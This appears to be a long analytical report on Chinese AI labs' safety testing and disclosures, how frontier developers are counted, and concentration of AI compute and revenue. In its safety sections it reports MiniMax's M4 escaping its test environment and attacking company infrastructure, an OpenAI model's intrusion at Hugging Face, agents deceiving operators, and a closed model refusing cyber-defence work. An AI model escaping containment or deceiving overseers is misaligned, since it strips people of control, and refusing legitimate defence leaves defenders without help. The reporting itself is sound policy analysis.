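Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). These safeguards should hold up better than refusals after a model is published, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skill instead of just removing its refusals. But hacking draws on ordinary programming, so a model that writes good code will keep some of the skill, and an attacker with suitable data can add more.

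It also has a drawback for defenders. Graylin and colleagues recount that after the OpenAI model's intrusion at Hugging Face in July, a closed American model refused to help with cyber defence, and the defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. A model with weaker cyber skills would have helped them less.

Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. A staged release gives testers time to find problems while the company can still withdraw access. That protection ends with the last stage, so it depends on the company being willing to stop the release before then.

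Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. This is the strongest restriction of the group, but the least clearly connected to safety. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in July that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision. A company that sells access to its best model has a reason not to give it away, whatever it thinks about misuse.

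These examples aren't enough to calculate a new percentage. At their average pace since 2021, the nine companies would have released about 30 models between mid-September and the end of November. Five careful releases out of 30 would be a large improvement on 3.6 percent, but still a small minority.

### How Concordia AI scores models

Companies' own reports are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor applies the same tests to models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In each area, the Monitor measures how capable a model is and how safely it behaves, and combines the two in a Risk Index. A high index can mean that a model is very capable, poorly protected, or both.

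In a simplified version of the index, a model's score is its capability, from 0 to 100, multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it fails to block. A model with a capability of 20 that blocks half of them scores 10. Its successor, with a capability of 80, blocks three quarters and scores 20. The score doubles despite the better safeguards because capability quadrupled while the share of unblocked requests only halved. If a user then strips the safeguards from the second model's weights, its score rises to 80. Scoring an open-weight model only in its original state can therefore greatly understate the danger.

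The first results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered models up to the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest risk index of any model rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, even though they were among the most capable. The cyber risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then fell. So Chinese companies had begun to reduce at least one frontier risk well before the autumn of 2026.

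Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One likely reason is that Chinese developers already train chatbots to refuse questions about forbidden political topics, and can use similar methods for questions about explosives. Keeping an agent from deceiving its operators is a different problem, and developers elsewhere haven't solved it either.

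In July 2026 Concordia launched a second version of the platform and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. A model's risk index can rise even if its safeguards improve. Part of the rise may also come from new tests in the second version, so comparing models within one version is more reliable than comparing results across versions.

Other outside tests have had similar results. Thorbecke writes that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic elements of losing control were already present and measurable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though well below those of the best closed American models. Outsiders can run such tests without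 the developer's permission because the weights are published, but the results often arrive only after the release.

### The state's own tests

CAICT, the state think tank, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. CAICT works with the AI Industry Alliance to recruit companies, which register their models voluntarily. The first tests measured how well models resist attacks such as instructions hidden in text.

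The most informative results concern coding models. In July 2025, CAICT published evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. ChinAI (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, points out that CAICT does not name most of the models in its reports. Readers therefore learn that 11 of the 15 carried at least a medium risk, but not which ones. CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which it did not name either, produced 200 percent more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it.

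Anonymity probably helps CAICT persuade companies to take part. It also removes most of the penalty for a bad result, since customers and journalists can't tell which company got it. CAICT said it would issue certificates and publicise results for its 2026 round, with tests in June and July. Certificates reward the companies that pass, but a missing certificate could mean a model failed or its developer never applied.

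The state's tests also cover much more than catastrophic risk. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. Another state-led benchmark, begun in July 2026, addresses data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). These are real problems, but a model could pass every test for them and still help someone break into a power station.

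### When a model fails

No Chinese company appears to have publicly cancelled a frontier model because of a failed safety test. That could mean that no model has failed badly enough, that companies fix the problems quietly, or that they release the models anyway.

Chinese rules don't ensure that the public can check what AI companies do about safety. Zhang Linghan, the law professor behind one of the draft AI laws, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that the regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular testing by simulated attack, and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". A company could comply by reporting a dangerous result to officials without telling the public.

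The clearest public case so far is MiniMax's M4, which Ma describes. During training and testing, the model broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and combined software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences, restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version, and said it would offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. Ma writes for the state-run *Global Times*, which presents the case as an example of corporate responsibility, and MiniMax may also have been advertising its model's abilities. But the company did change its release after a test, which few others have publicly done.

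American developers do not set a high standard here. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approach a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. No American or Chinese company scored above a C- for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

### Why the companies are doing more

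Mandatory content rules explain why Chinese companies have people who test models at all. Graylin reported from Shanghai in July that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Some of them said that a chip shortage leaves less computing power for testing. That is plausible, but they also have a motive to say it, because they want Washington to lift its export controls. Compliance does not explain the autumn's changes very well, because the content rules don't require a company to hire outsiders to test whether its model could escape control.

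Foreign customers better explain why the companies publish reports. Chatbots and other text services earn little in China, so the companies increasingly depend on revenue from abroad. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. In November, the US government was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A company that must tell its customers it uses a Chinese model would want a safety document to show them. This gives Chinese developers more reason to test for dangers that buyers ask about, such as cyberattacks, than for dangers that appear only inside the developer's laboratory.

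Pressure at home increased during the same months. Regulators published Framework 3.0 in September, officials announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and by late October China had new export controls on AI. Concordia AI did not expect the controls to end open-weight releases, but they give companies a reason to think before publishing their strongest models. However, Concordia was already reporting on the staged release of GLM-5.3 on September 10, four days before the framework came out. Zhipu may have known about the framework in advance, or the summer's hacking incidents may have worried both companies and regulators.

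Some executives probably believe the danger is real. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation to keep the world safe. No customer asked him to say this, but it also suits a company that wants access to foreign markets. Better evidence that executives believe in the danger would be a step that set their company back and brought it no credit, such as a delay that became public only years later.

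The timing and form of the changes suggest that companies were responding mostly to customers and regulators. This is less discouraging for an agreement on limits than it sounds, because other governments can decide which safety tests a model must pass before their own companies may buy it. That is easier than changing what a founder in Beijing believes. The risk is that developers will then run only those tests.

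### Tencent's Hy4 as a worked example

Tencent was not one of the original signers in Seoul, and the alliance's pledge is too loose to show much about any company. The first question therefore helps little in judging Hy4, and the answer to the second depends on dates.

On August 28, 2026, Tencent (2026) published a preview version of Hy4 with 770 billion parameters, which anyone could download. When it announced the finished model on November 4, Tencent (2026) said it planned to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days". If the launch was on November 4, the card came too late to count as published at or before launch. If the launch means the release of the final weights, the card may have been in time. The second reading makes more sense for an open-weight model, because a company can withdraw a service after launch but can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

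A lack of safety results for the preview would be harder to excuse, because its weights had been public for nearly ten weeks when Tencent announced the finished model. The final model differs in that it can also interpret images, but testing it could no longer affect what people did with the preview. Unless Tencent published separate results for the preview in August, outsiders had to trust that it was safe.

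Hy4's outside evaluation is better than that of any earlier model from a major Chinese company. How much better depends on details worth checking in any system card: who chose and paid the evaluators, how long they had, whether they tested the model without its safeguards, and whether they could publish a bad result. The Future of Life Institute judged in 2025 that outside reviews across the industry were far from independent, so these doubts also apply to American system cards.

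Tencent also held something back, by limiting the cybersecurity material in the training data, and it planned to publish the weights. That is reasonable if the tests confirmed that the model's remaining cybersecurity skills were modest. The hardest thing to establish is which test result would have led Tencent to keep the weights closed. If a company names such a result in advance, others can later hold the company to it.

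On this evidence, Tencent has gone from the usual silence about safety to one of the better disclosures in China, but it released the first weights before the safety results, which is a serious flaw. Its next preview will be a good test of whether it fixes this, because publishing the results first would delay the weights by only a few weeks.

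## Deciding which companies count as frontier developers

Tencent trains its own large models, but whether that makes it a frontier developer depends on how near the top a company has to be. Whether only a few companies build frontier AI, as people often say, depends on the same threshold. Counts published in 2026 range from 5 to 47, mainly because the people who made them were counting different things.

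Most definitions of a frontier developer use one of four tests. A company can qualify by training a model with more than a set amount of compute, by having a model within a set number of months of the best one, by offering the best quality at a given price, or by having an unreleased model stronger than any public one.

### Training compute

Lawmakers like to define frontier developers by training compute because a company can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on how to measure intelligence. Compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a company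 becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above that threshold, and a large frontier developer if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, had found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, made by 12 developers. The list included Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Yet DeepSeek's R1 outscored every model Meta or Mistral had released. xAI's Grok-3 was the only clear case above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was a speculative one.

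Outsiders have to infer who has passed the higher threshold since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers, of which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used the least compute at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100 equivalents. A tenth of those chips, running at a third of their rated speed, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four weeks. All five developers have therefore probably passed the threshold, but it is unclear whether the Chinese developers have.

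A fixed threshold also ages quickly, because the compute behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. In 2025 Epoch projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Nor does more compute always produce a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

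### Months behind the best model

A direct test of capability avoids that problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A company's lag is the time since the world record first passed the company's best score. Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3, scores 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level on March 5, 2026, so on September 1 Moonshot was just under six months behind.

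By this method, only Anthropic and OpenAI are within three months of the record in Epoch AI's data from that date. Extending the limit to six months adds Moonshot, Google and Alibaba, and extending it to seven adds SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Meta. A one-year limit also includes Zhipu and Thinking Machines, an American start-up, for a total of ten companies.

The jump from five to eight shows how easily such counts change. Alibaba's best model is within the six-month limit and SpaceXAI's is not, but their scores differ by less than 0.3 points, and the 90 percent interval around each score is nearly 4 points wide. Epoch also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make Moonshot and Alibaba look closer to the record than they are.

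Some analysts use a fixed score instead. In July 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 on its index. Google was not among them, but its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on October 28. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A fixed score also gets easier to reach over time. In August, Willison (2026) reported a score of 52 for an Alibaba model with only 27 billion parameters, small enough that many companies could train one like it.

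### Quality for the price

A customer may need only the best model it can afford. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, therefore uses a measure called the AI Economic Frontier, which is the highest quality on sale at each price. The measure comes from *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek's R1 shows why price matters. It scored about three points below OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's scale, so it set no record for capability, but it cost users about a tenth as much as other leading models.

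The OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers reaching this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Few stay there for more than a few months.

The July figures from Artificial Analysis show how a company can drop off the frontier. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and cost $2.75 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 for $1.04. Both were on the frontier, since a buyer could not get either score for less. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was also on it, with a score of 54 for $0.31. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level a week earlier, but it was no longer on the frontier because it scored 51 for $0.32, which was both worse and more expensive than Grok. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was off the frontier too, because it scored 51 for $0.26 and OpenAI's smaller Luna matched that score for $0.21.

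The OECD measures price per token, so its list may differ from one based on price per task. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many tokens to finish a task. The OECD also includes developers of cheap, weak models, which matter to buyers but have little bearing on catastrophic risk.

### Unreleased models

A model can be dangerous before anyone can buy it, as OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face during a test showed. Private access also gives the chosen users an advantage. The OECD cites Anthropic's release of its Mythos models only to selected companies. DemandSphere, which tracks model releases, reports that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders and its own teams. In June 2026, the top model on Artificial Analysis's index was unavailable to customers and scored four points higher than the best model they could use.

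Outsiders can't inspect a company's unreleased models, but they can partly infer their strength from past releases. Shortly before its release, each record-setting model was already stronger than any public one. Of the 13 models that set records on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. At least three companies have therefore met this test at some point. Others may have met it without releasing the model. MiniMax may be one of them, since it kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version, but nobody has shown that the full version beats the best American models.

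### One table, several different groups

The table shows the results of the four tests, using the latest comparable figures. The price column covers only models that score above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index.

| Developer | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2026 | Months behind the record, September 1, 2026 | Best quality for its price, July 2026 | Known to have held a model stronger than any public one |
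|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Probably | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Probably | 5.9 | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | Unknown | 5.9 | If under $1.04 per task | No |
| Alibaba | Unknown | 5.9 | No | No |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Probably | 6.8 | No | No |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | 6.8 | No | No |
| Zhipu | Unknown | 9.4 | No | No |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | 10.8 | No | No |
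| **Count** | **About 5, plus any Chinese developers** | **5 within six months, 10 within twelve** | **3 or 4** | **At least 3** |

The compute test and the six-month capability test each give about five companies, but the capability test has Moonshot and Alibaba in place of SpaceXAI and Meta. Two people could therefore agree that there are about five frontier developers but disagree about whether any of them is Chinese. Only Anthropic and OpenAI pass every test. Google's entries for capability and price are the most out of date, because both predate Gemini 4.

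### Why the OECD counts 47 and Epoch AI tracks five

The OECD also publishes a much larger count, which covers developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding. It rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of active text-to-text models grew even faster, from 22 to 453. The average rose from about two and a half models per developer to nearly ten, so most new models did not add a competitor.

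Part of the rise in developers may come from how the OECD collects its data. At least 15 organisations in Epoch's index released models in 2023, so the 9 developers in the OECD's count cannot be everyone who had built a language model by January 2024. If the OECD counts only developers whose models are sold through the services it follows, some of the growth could be older developers joining those services. That would still benefit buyers, but it would mean that fewer new companies had learned to build models than the rise suggests.

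Epoch AI has no single count of frontier developers. Its study of who uses AI chips tracks only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which it describes as five of the top frontier developers. They are the largest users of compute that Epoch could identify. The study's estimates depend on evidence such as disclosed power capacity and financial filings. Epoch's *Leading AI companies* also lists a report on the revenue of China's six leading AI firms.

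Both organisations can be right because the number of companies that sell a usable language model can grow while the number that can afford the largest training runs stays small. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" in the same brief that reports 47 developers. The count of five is the relevant one for judging whether a few companies dominate frontier AI, while the 47 better reflects how much choice customers have.

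### Fine-tuning, copying and renting

Many companies train another developer's model further, as Cursor did with Kimi. Epoch doesn't count the result as a new model, and it counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. By contrast, JD Supra's *California SB 53* advises companies to add up the compute for every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified, and compare the total with 10²⁶ FLOP.

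Ignoring fine-tuning is reasonable when it only changes a model's tone or teaches it a company's products. But R1 scored 6.6 points above V3, which is nearly six months of progress at the pace Epoch has measured since late 2024. A company that improved someone else's open-weight model by as much could reach the frontier without paying for a large training run from scratch. The sensible rule is to test the finished model and count the company if the further training brought the model to the frontier.

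Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, raises a similar problem. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said on July 22, 2026, that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, and that experts had doubts about the claim. The two models were released 37 days apart, which leaves little time to build a whole model that way, though Moonshot could have used Claude's answers in the last stage of training.

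Moonshot counts as a frontier developer under the capability test whether or not the charge of copying is true, because Kimi K3 has the same capabilities either way. But the charge affects whether an agreement to slow development has to include Moonshot. A company that depends on copying the leaders will slow down when they do, so an agreement might work without it, but it has to include any company that can make the same progress alone.

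Developers that rent their compute are the easiest borderline case to settle, because the developer is whoever decides what to train. Cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so counting only the owners of large computing fleets would leave out the two companies that pass every test above. The owners still matter to an agreement, because they can see how many chips a tenant uses and could cut it off. Some also compete with their tenants. Anthropic, for example, rents from Google and SpaceX.

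Renting also makes each developer's size harder to measure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's Claude for their own customers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Including or excluding the chips used for this can change Epoch's estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI by around 10 to 25 percent, which is not enough to remove either from the top group.

### Choosing the test by purpose

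When the concern is market power, the companies to count are those whose models are close substitutes in quality and price. A buyer is safe from a dominant seller if it can switch to a model that is about as good and costs about the same, so the count depends on the quality the buyer needs. A hospital that needs the best model may have two suppliers, while a shop that wants a simple chatbot has dozens. Rival developers may still depend on the same few chipmakers, which calls for a separate measure.

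For catastrophic risk, the count should include every developer that has reached a level of capability that seems dangerous, even if only with an unreleased model. Counting by months behind the leader is misleading here, because a model does not become safer when a rival builds a better one. In August 2025 only OpenAI had a model that scored 150 on Epoch's index, but a year later ten developers did. If 150 had been the dangerous level, the number of companies to worry about would have grown from one to ten, even if the number within six months of the record had stayed the same. Before training, when there is no model to test, compute is a useful substitute for measured capability.

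An agreement to pause should include every company that could catch up with the leaders before the pause ends. If the leaders stopped and everyone else continued at their usual pace, a company seven months behind would catch up in seven months. On the September figures, a six-month pause would need five signatories and a twelve-month pause would need ten. MiniMax, then nearly 13 months behind, would have to join a pause of 13 months or more.

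## Measuring the concentration of computing power and revenue

To judge how far a few companies dominate AI, one needs to know each developer's resources as well as the number of developers. A simple count gives SpaceXAI the same weight as OpenAI, which used nearly three times as much compute at the end of 2025. Outsiders can best estimate compute, which limits what a developer can train, and revenue, which helps pay for more compute.

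Compute has to be measured both by owner and by user, because many companies that own AI chips rent them to others. For example, chips that Google rents to Anthropic count as Google's in a table of owners and as Anthropic's in a table of users.

### Who owns the chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales, as its *Methodology* describes. Epoch first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from the designer's revenue and average chip prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, has said that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Analysts have estimated individual customers' shares, attributing 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, for example, or about 21 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Epoch checks such shares against the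 buyers' reported spending on equipment.

Epoch's estimates for other owners involve less guesswork. Google and Amazon also own chips they designed themselves, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, and Epoch counts all of these as theirs. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch's estimate of CoreWeave's chips implied revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

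By this method, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These five American companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. An earlier Epoch AI post gave their share as about two-thirds. At least part of the difference is due to revision or rounding, since Epoch AI's figure for early 2024 also went up, from about 60 to 63 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at roughly 25 percent, several times that of all Chinese companies together.

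The estimate for Google is about 5 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3 to 5.9 million. Ownership is also loosely defined. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some data centres attributed to a technology company partly belong to outside investors.

A bigger problem is that the shares date from the end of 2025 and may have changed considerably since then. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is a tenth of all the AI compute that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

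### Who uses them

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electricity capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling, divides the capacity by the power each type of chip and its server draw, and gets 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so their agreement lends the estimate some support.

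The estimate for Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet its reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

Epoch estimates Google DeepMind's computing power at 1.58 million H100 equivalents. It multiplies Google's total of 4.98 million by the share installed and running (69 percent) and by DeepMind's share of those (46 percent). DeepMind's share is largely a guess and could be from 32 to 67 percent. Epoch estimates the computing power of Meta's frontier laboratory in a similar way, and describes its assumption about how Meta divides its chips as "vibe-sy".

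| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| **Total** | **6.13** | | **38%** |

Epoch AI published the compute figures in September 2026. The shares assume that chips start running about three months after they are sold, which puts 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used around half. The new figures are consistent with Epoch AI's rougher estimates from May in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent and the five developers' combined share at probably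 less than half.

Most of the world's AI compute was used for something other than frontier AI. Some is used to select the advertisements and posts people see on social media, and some to run open-weight models or smaller developers' models. Frontier developers could therefore grow for a while just by renting a larger share of existing compute.

### Developers that rent

OpenAI and Anthropic count as two independent developers, but they rent nearly all their compute, increasingly from the same companies. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supplied most of OpenAI's compute, while Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI, by May 2026 OpenAI had also signed with Amazon and Google, and Anthropic with CoreWeave.

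Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. It belongs to SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic. Based on the December figures, the deal would raise Anthropic's compute to about 1.5 million H100 equivalents and halve SpaceXAI's. The table of owners would not change, because SpaceX would still own the data centre.

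Anthropic's IPO filing shows how closely such contracts tie a developer to its suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, even for capacity it never uses. By November 10, its total purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). About half of that is due in the years to 2030.

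The SpaceX contracts carry the opposite risk. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended* that either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. At full delivery the contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month, so a quarter's bill would nearly equal what Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace the capacity, before much of its longer-term capacity is due.

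Anthropic may be less dependent than this suggests. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it has spread its compute over several suppliers. Google and Amazon together expect more than $230 billion from Anthropic, so they would suffer if it failed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. But having several suppliers helps mainly when one of them fails to deliver. It would help much less in a general chip shortage, or if the US government gave all of them the same order.

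Fixed payments also limit a developer's freedom to slow down. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic has at least $475 billion of cloud commitments, while its contracts often let customers leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic paused the release of new models and customers left for a rival, it would still have to pay most of its suppliers.

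### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, which is 100 squared, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Squaring gives extra weight to large shares, so one company with 20 percent adds 400 points, while two with 10 percent each add 200 in total. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

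Suppose first that five owners split 66 percent of the world's AI compute equally. Each has 13.2 percent, which gives 174 points when squared, so the five contribute about 870 points. If all other owners are tiny, the total stays below the 1,000 mark, even though five companies hold two-thirds of the compute. With the newer figure of 71 percent, each has 14.2 percent and the sum is 1,008, just above the mark.

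The real shares are unequal, which raises the index further. The table uses Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, out of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide.

| Owner | Million H100 equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
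| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| **Total** | **15.6** | **78%** | **about 1,250** |

The remaining 22 percent belongs to Chinese companies and many smaller owners. Even if all the Chinese companies were one firm and each of the others held 1 percent, they would add only about 40 points to the index. The index is therefore between 1,250 and 1,300, and Google's share accounts for half of it. Using the low end of Epoch's interval for Google's share gives an index of about 1,100, and using the high end gives about 1,500. Ownership of AI compute is moderately concentrated in all of these cases.

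### What the index leaves out

An HHI depends heavily on how one defines the market. The five frontier developers each use 11 percent or less of the world's AI compute, so they contribute only about 325 points to an index covering all of it. This low figure shows that frontier developers had not cornered the world's AI chips by the end of 2025. If the market includes only the compute that the five use between them, the index is about 2,200, though even five equal companies would score 2,000. This higher figure would describe frontier development if nobody else did any, and it leaves out every Chinese developer because Epoch has no comparable estimates for them.

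The index also assumes that companies are independent of one another, so it could understate concentration. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's investors, which means Google owns part of a company that competes with its own laboratory, DeepMind. Among the five developers, DeepMind has about 26 percent of the compute and Anthropic 19 percent. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, so counting them as one company would add about 1,000 points and bring the total to 3,200.

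Google does not control Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, held mostly by strategic business partners. A company set up by the founders is to hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. But non-voting shares still earn money. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. An investor with that much at stake has less reason to want its own models to take Anthropic's customers.

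The index also doesn't show when rival developers depend on the same supplier. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents. A 65 percent share alone contributes over 4,200 points, so chip design is far more concentrated than chip ownership. A fault in Nvidia's chips or a halt in its deliveries would affect most of the owners in the table at once.

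Public filings show only some of these ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with 2026 filings by its suppliers, investors and hosts. It found eighteen relationships, but the two sides named each other in only four. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, but its prospectus does not name Akamai.

### Revenue

AI revenue is growing so fast that any measure of it depends heavily on the period chosen, although revenue looks easier to measure than compute because companies count it themselves. Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It then earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Four such quarters would total $67 billion, but at the end of October Anthropic reported a run rate, which projects recent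 sales over a full year, of $81 billion. Journalists who compare one company's run rate with another's quarterly results can easily get the ranking wrong. A run rate also assumes that customers keep buying at the same pace, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, notes that Anthropic warned of slower growth in the same filing.

Developers also differ in how they record sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model. Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue, and counts the computing costs and the cloud company's cut as expenses. Until 2026 OpenAI booked only $20 of such a sale by Microsoft, and did not pay for the computing. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received nothing from these sales, so they no longer appear in its revenue, even though customers are still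 using its models.

Epoch AI estimates that about $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025 came through cloud partners. Under OpenAI's old method, Anthropic would have booked only $200 million of that, and its total would have been $3.7 billion, or 18 percent less. Comparing the two companies' headline figures therefore overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

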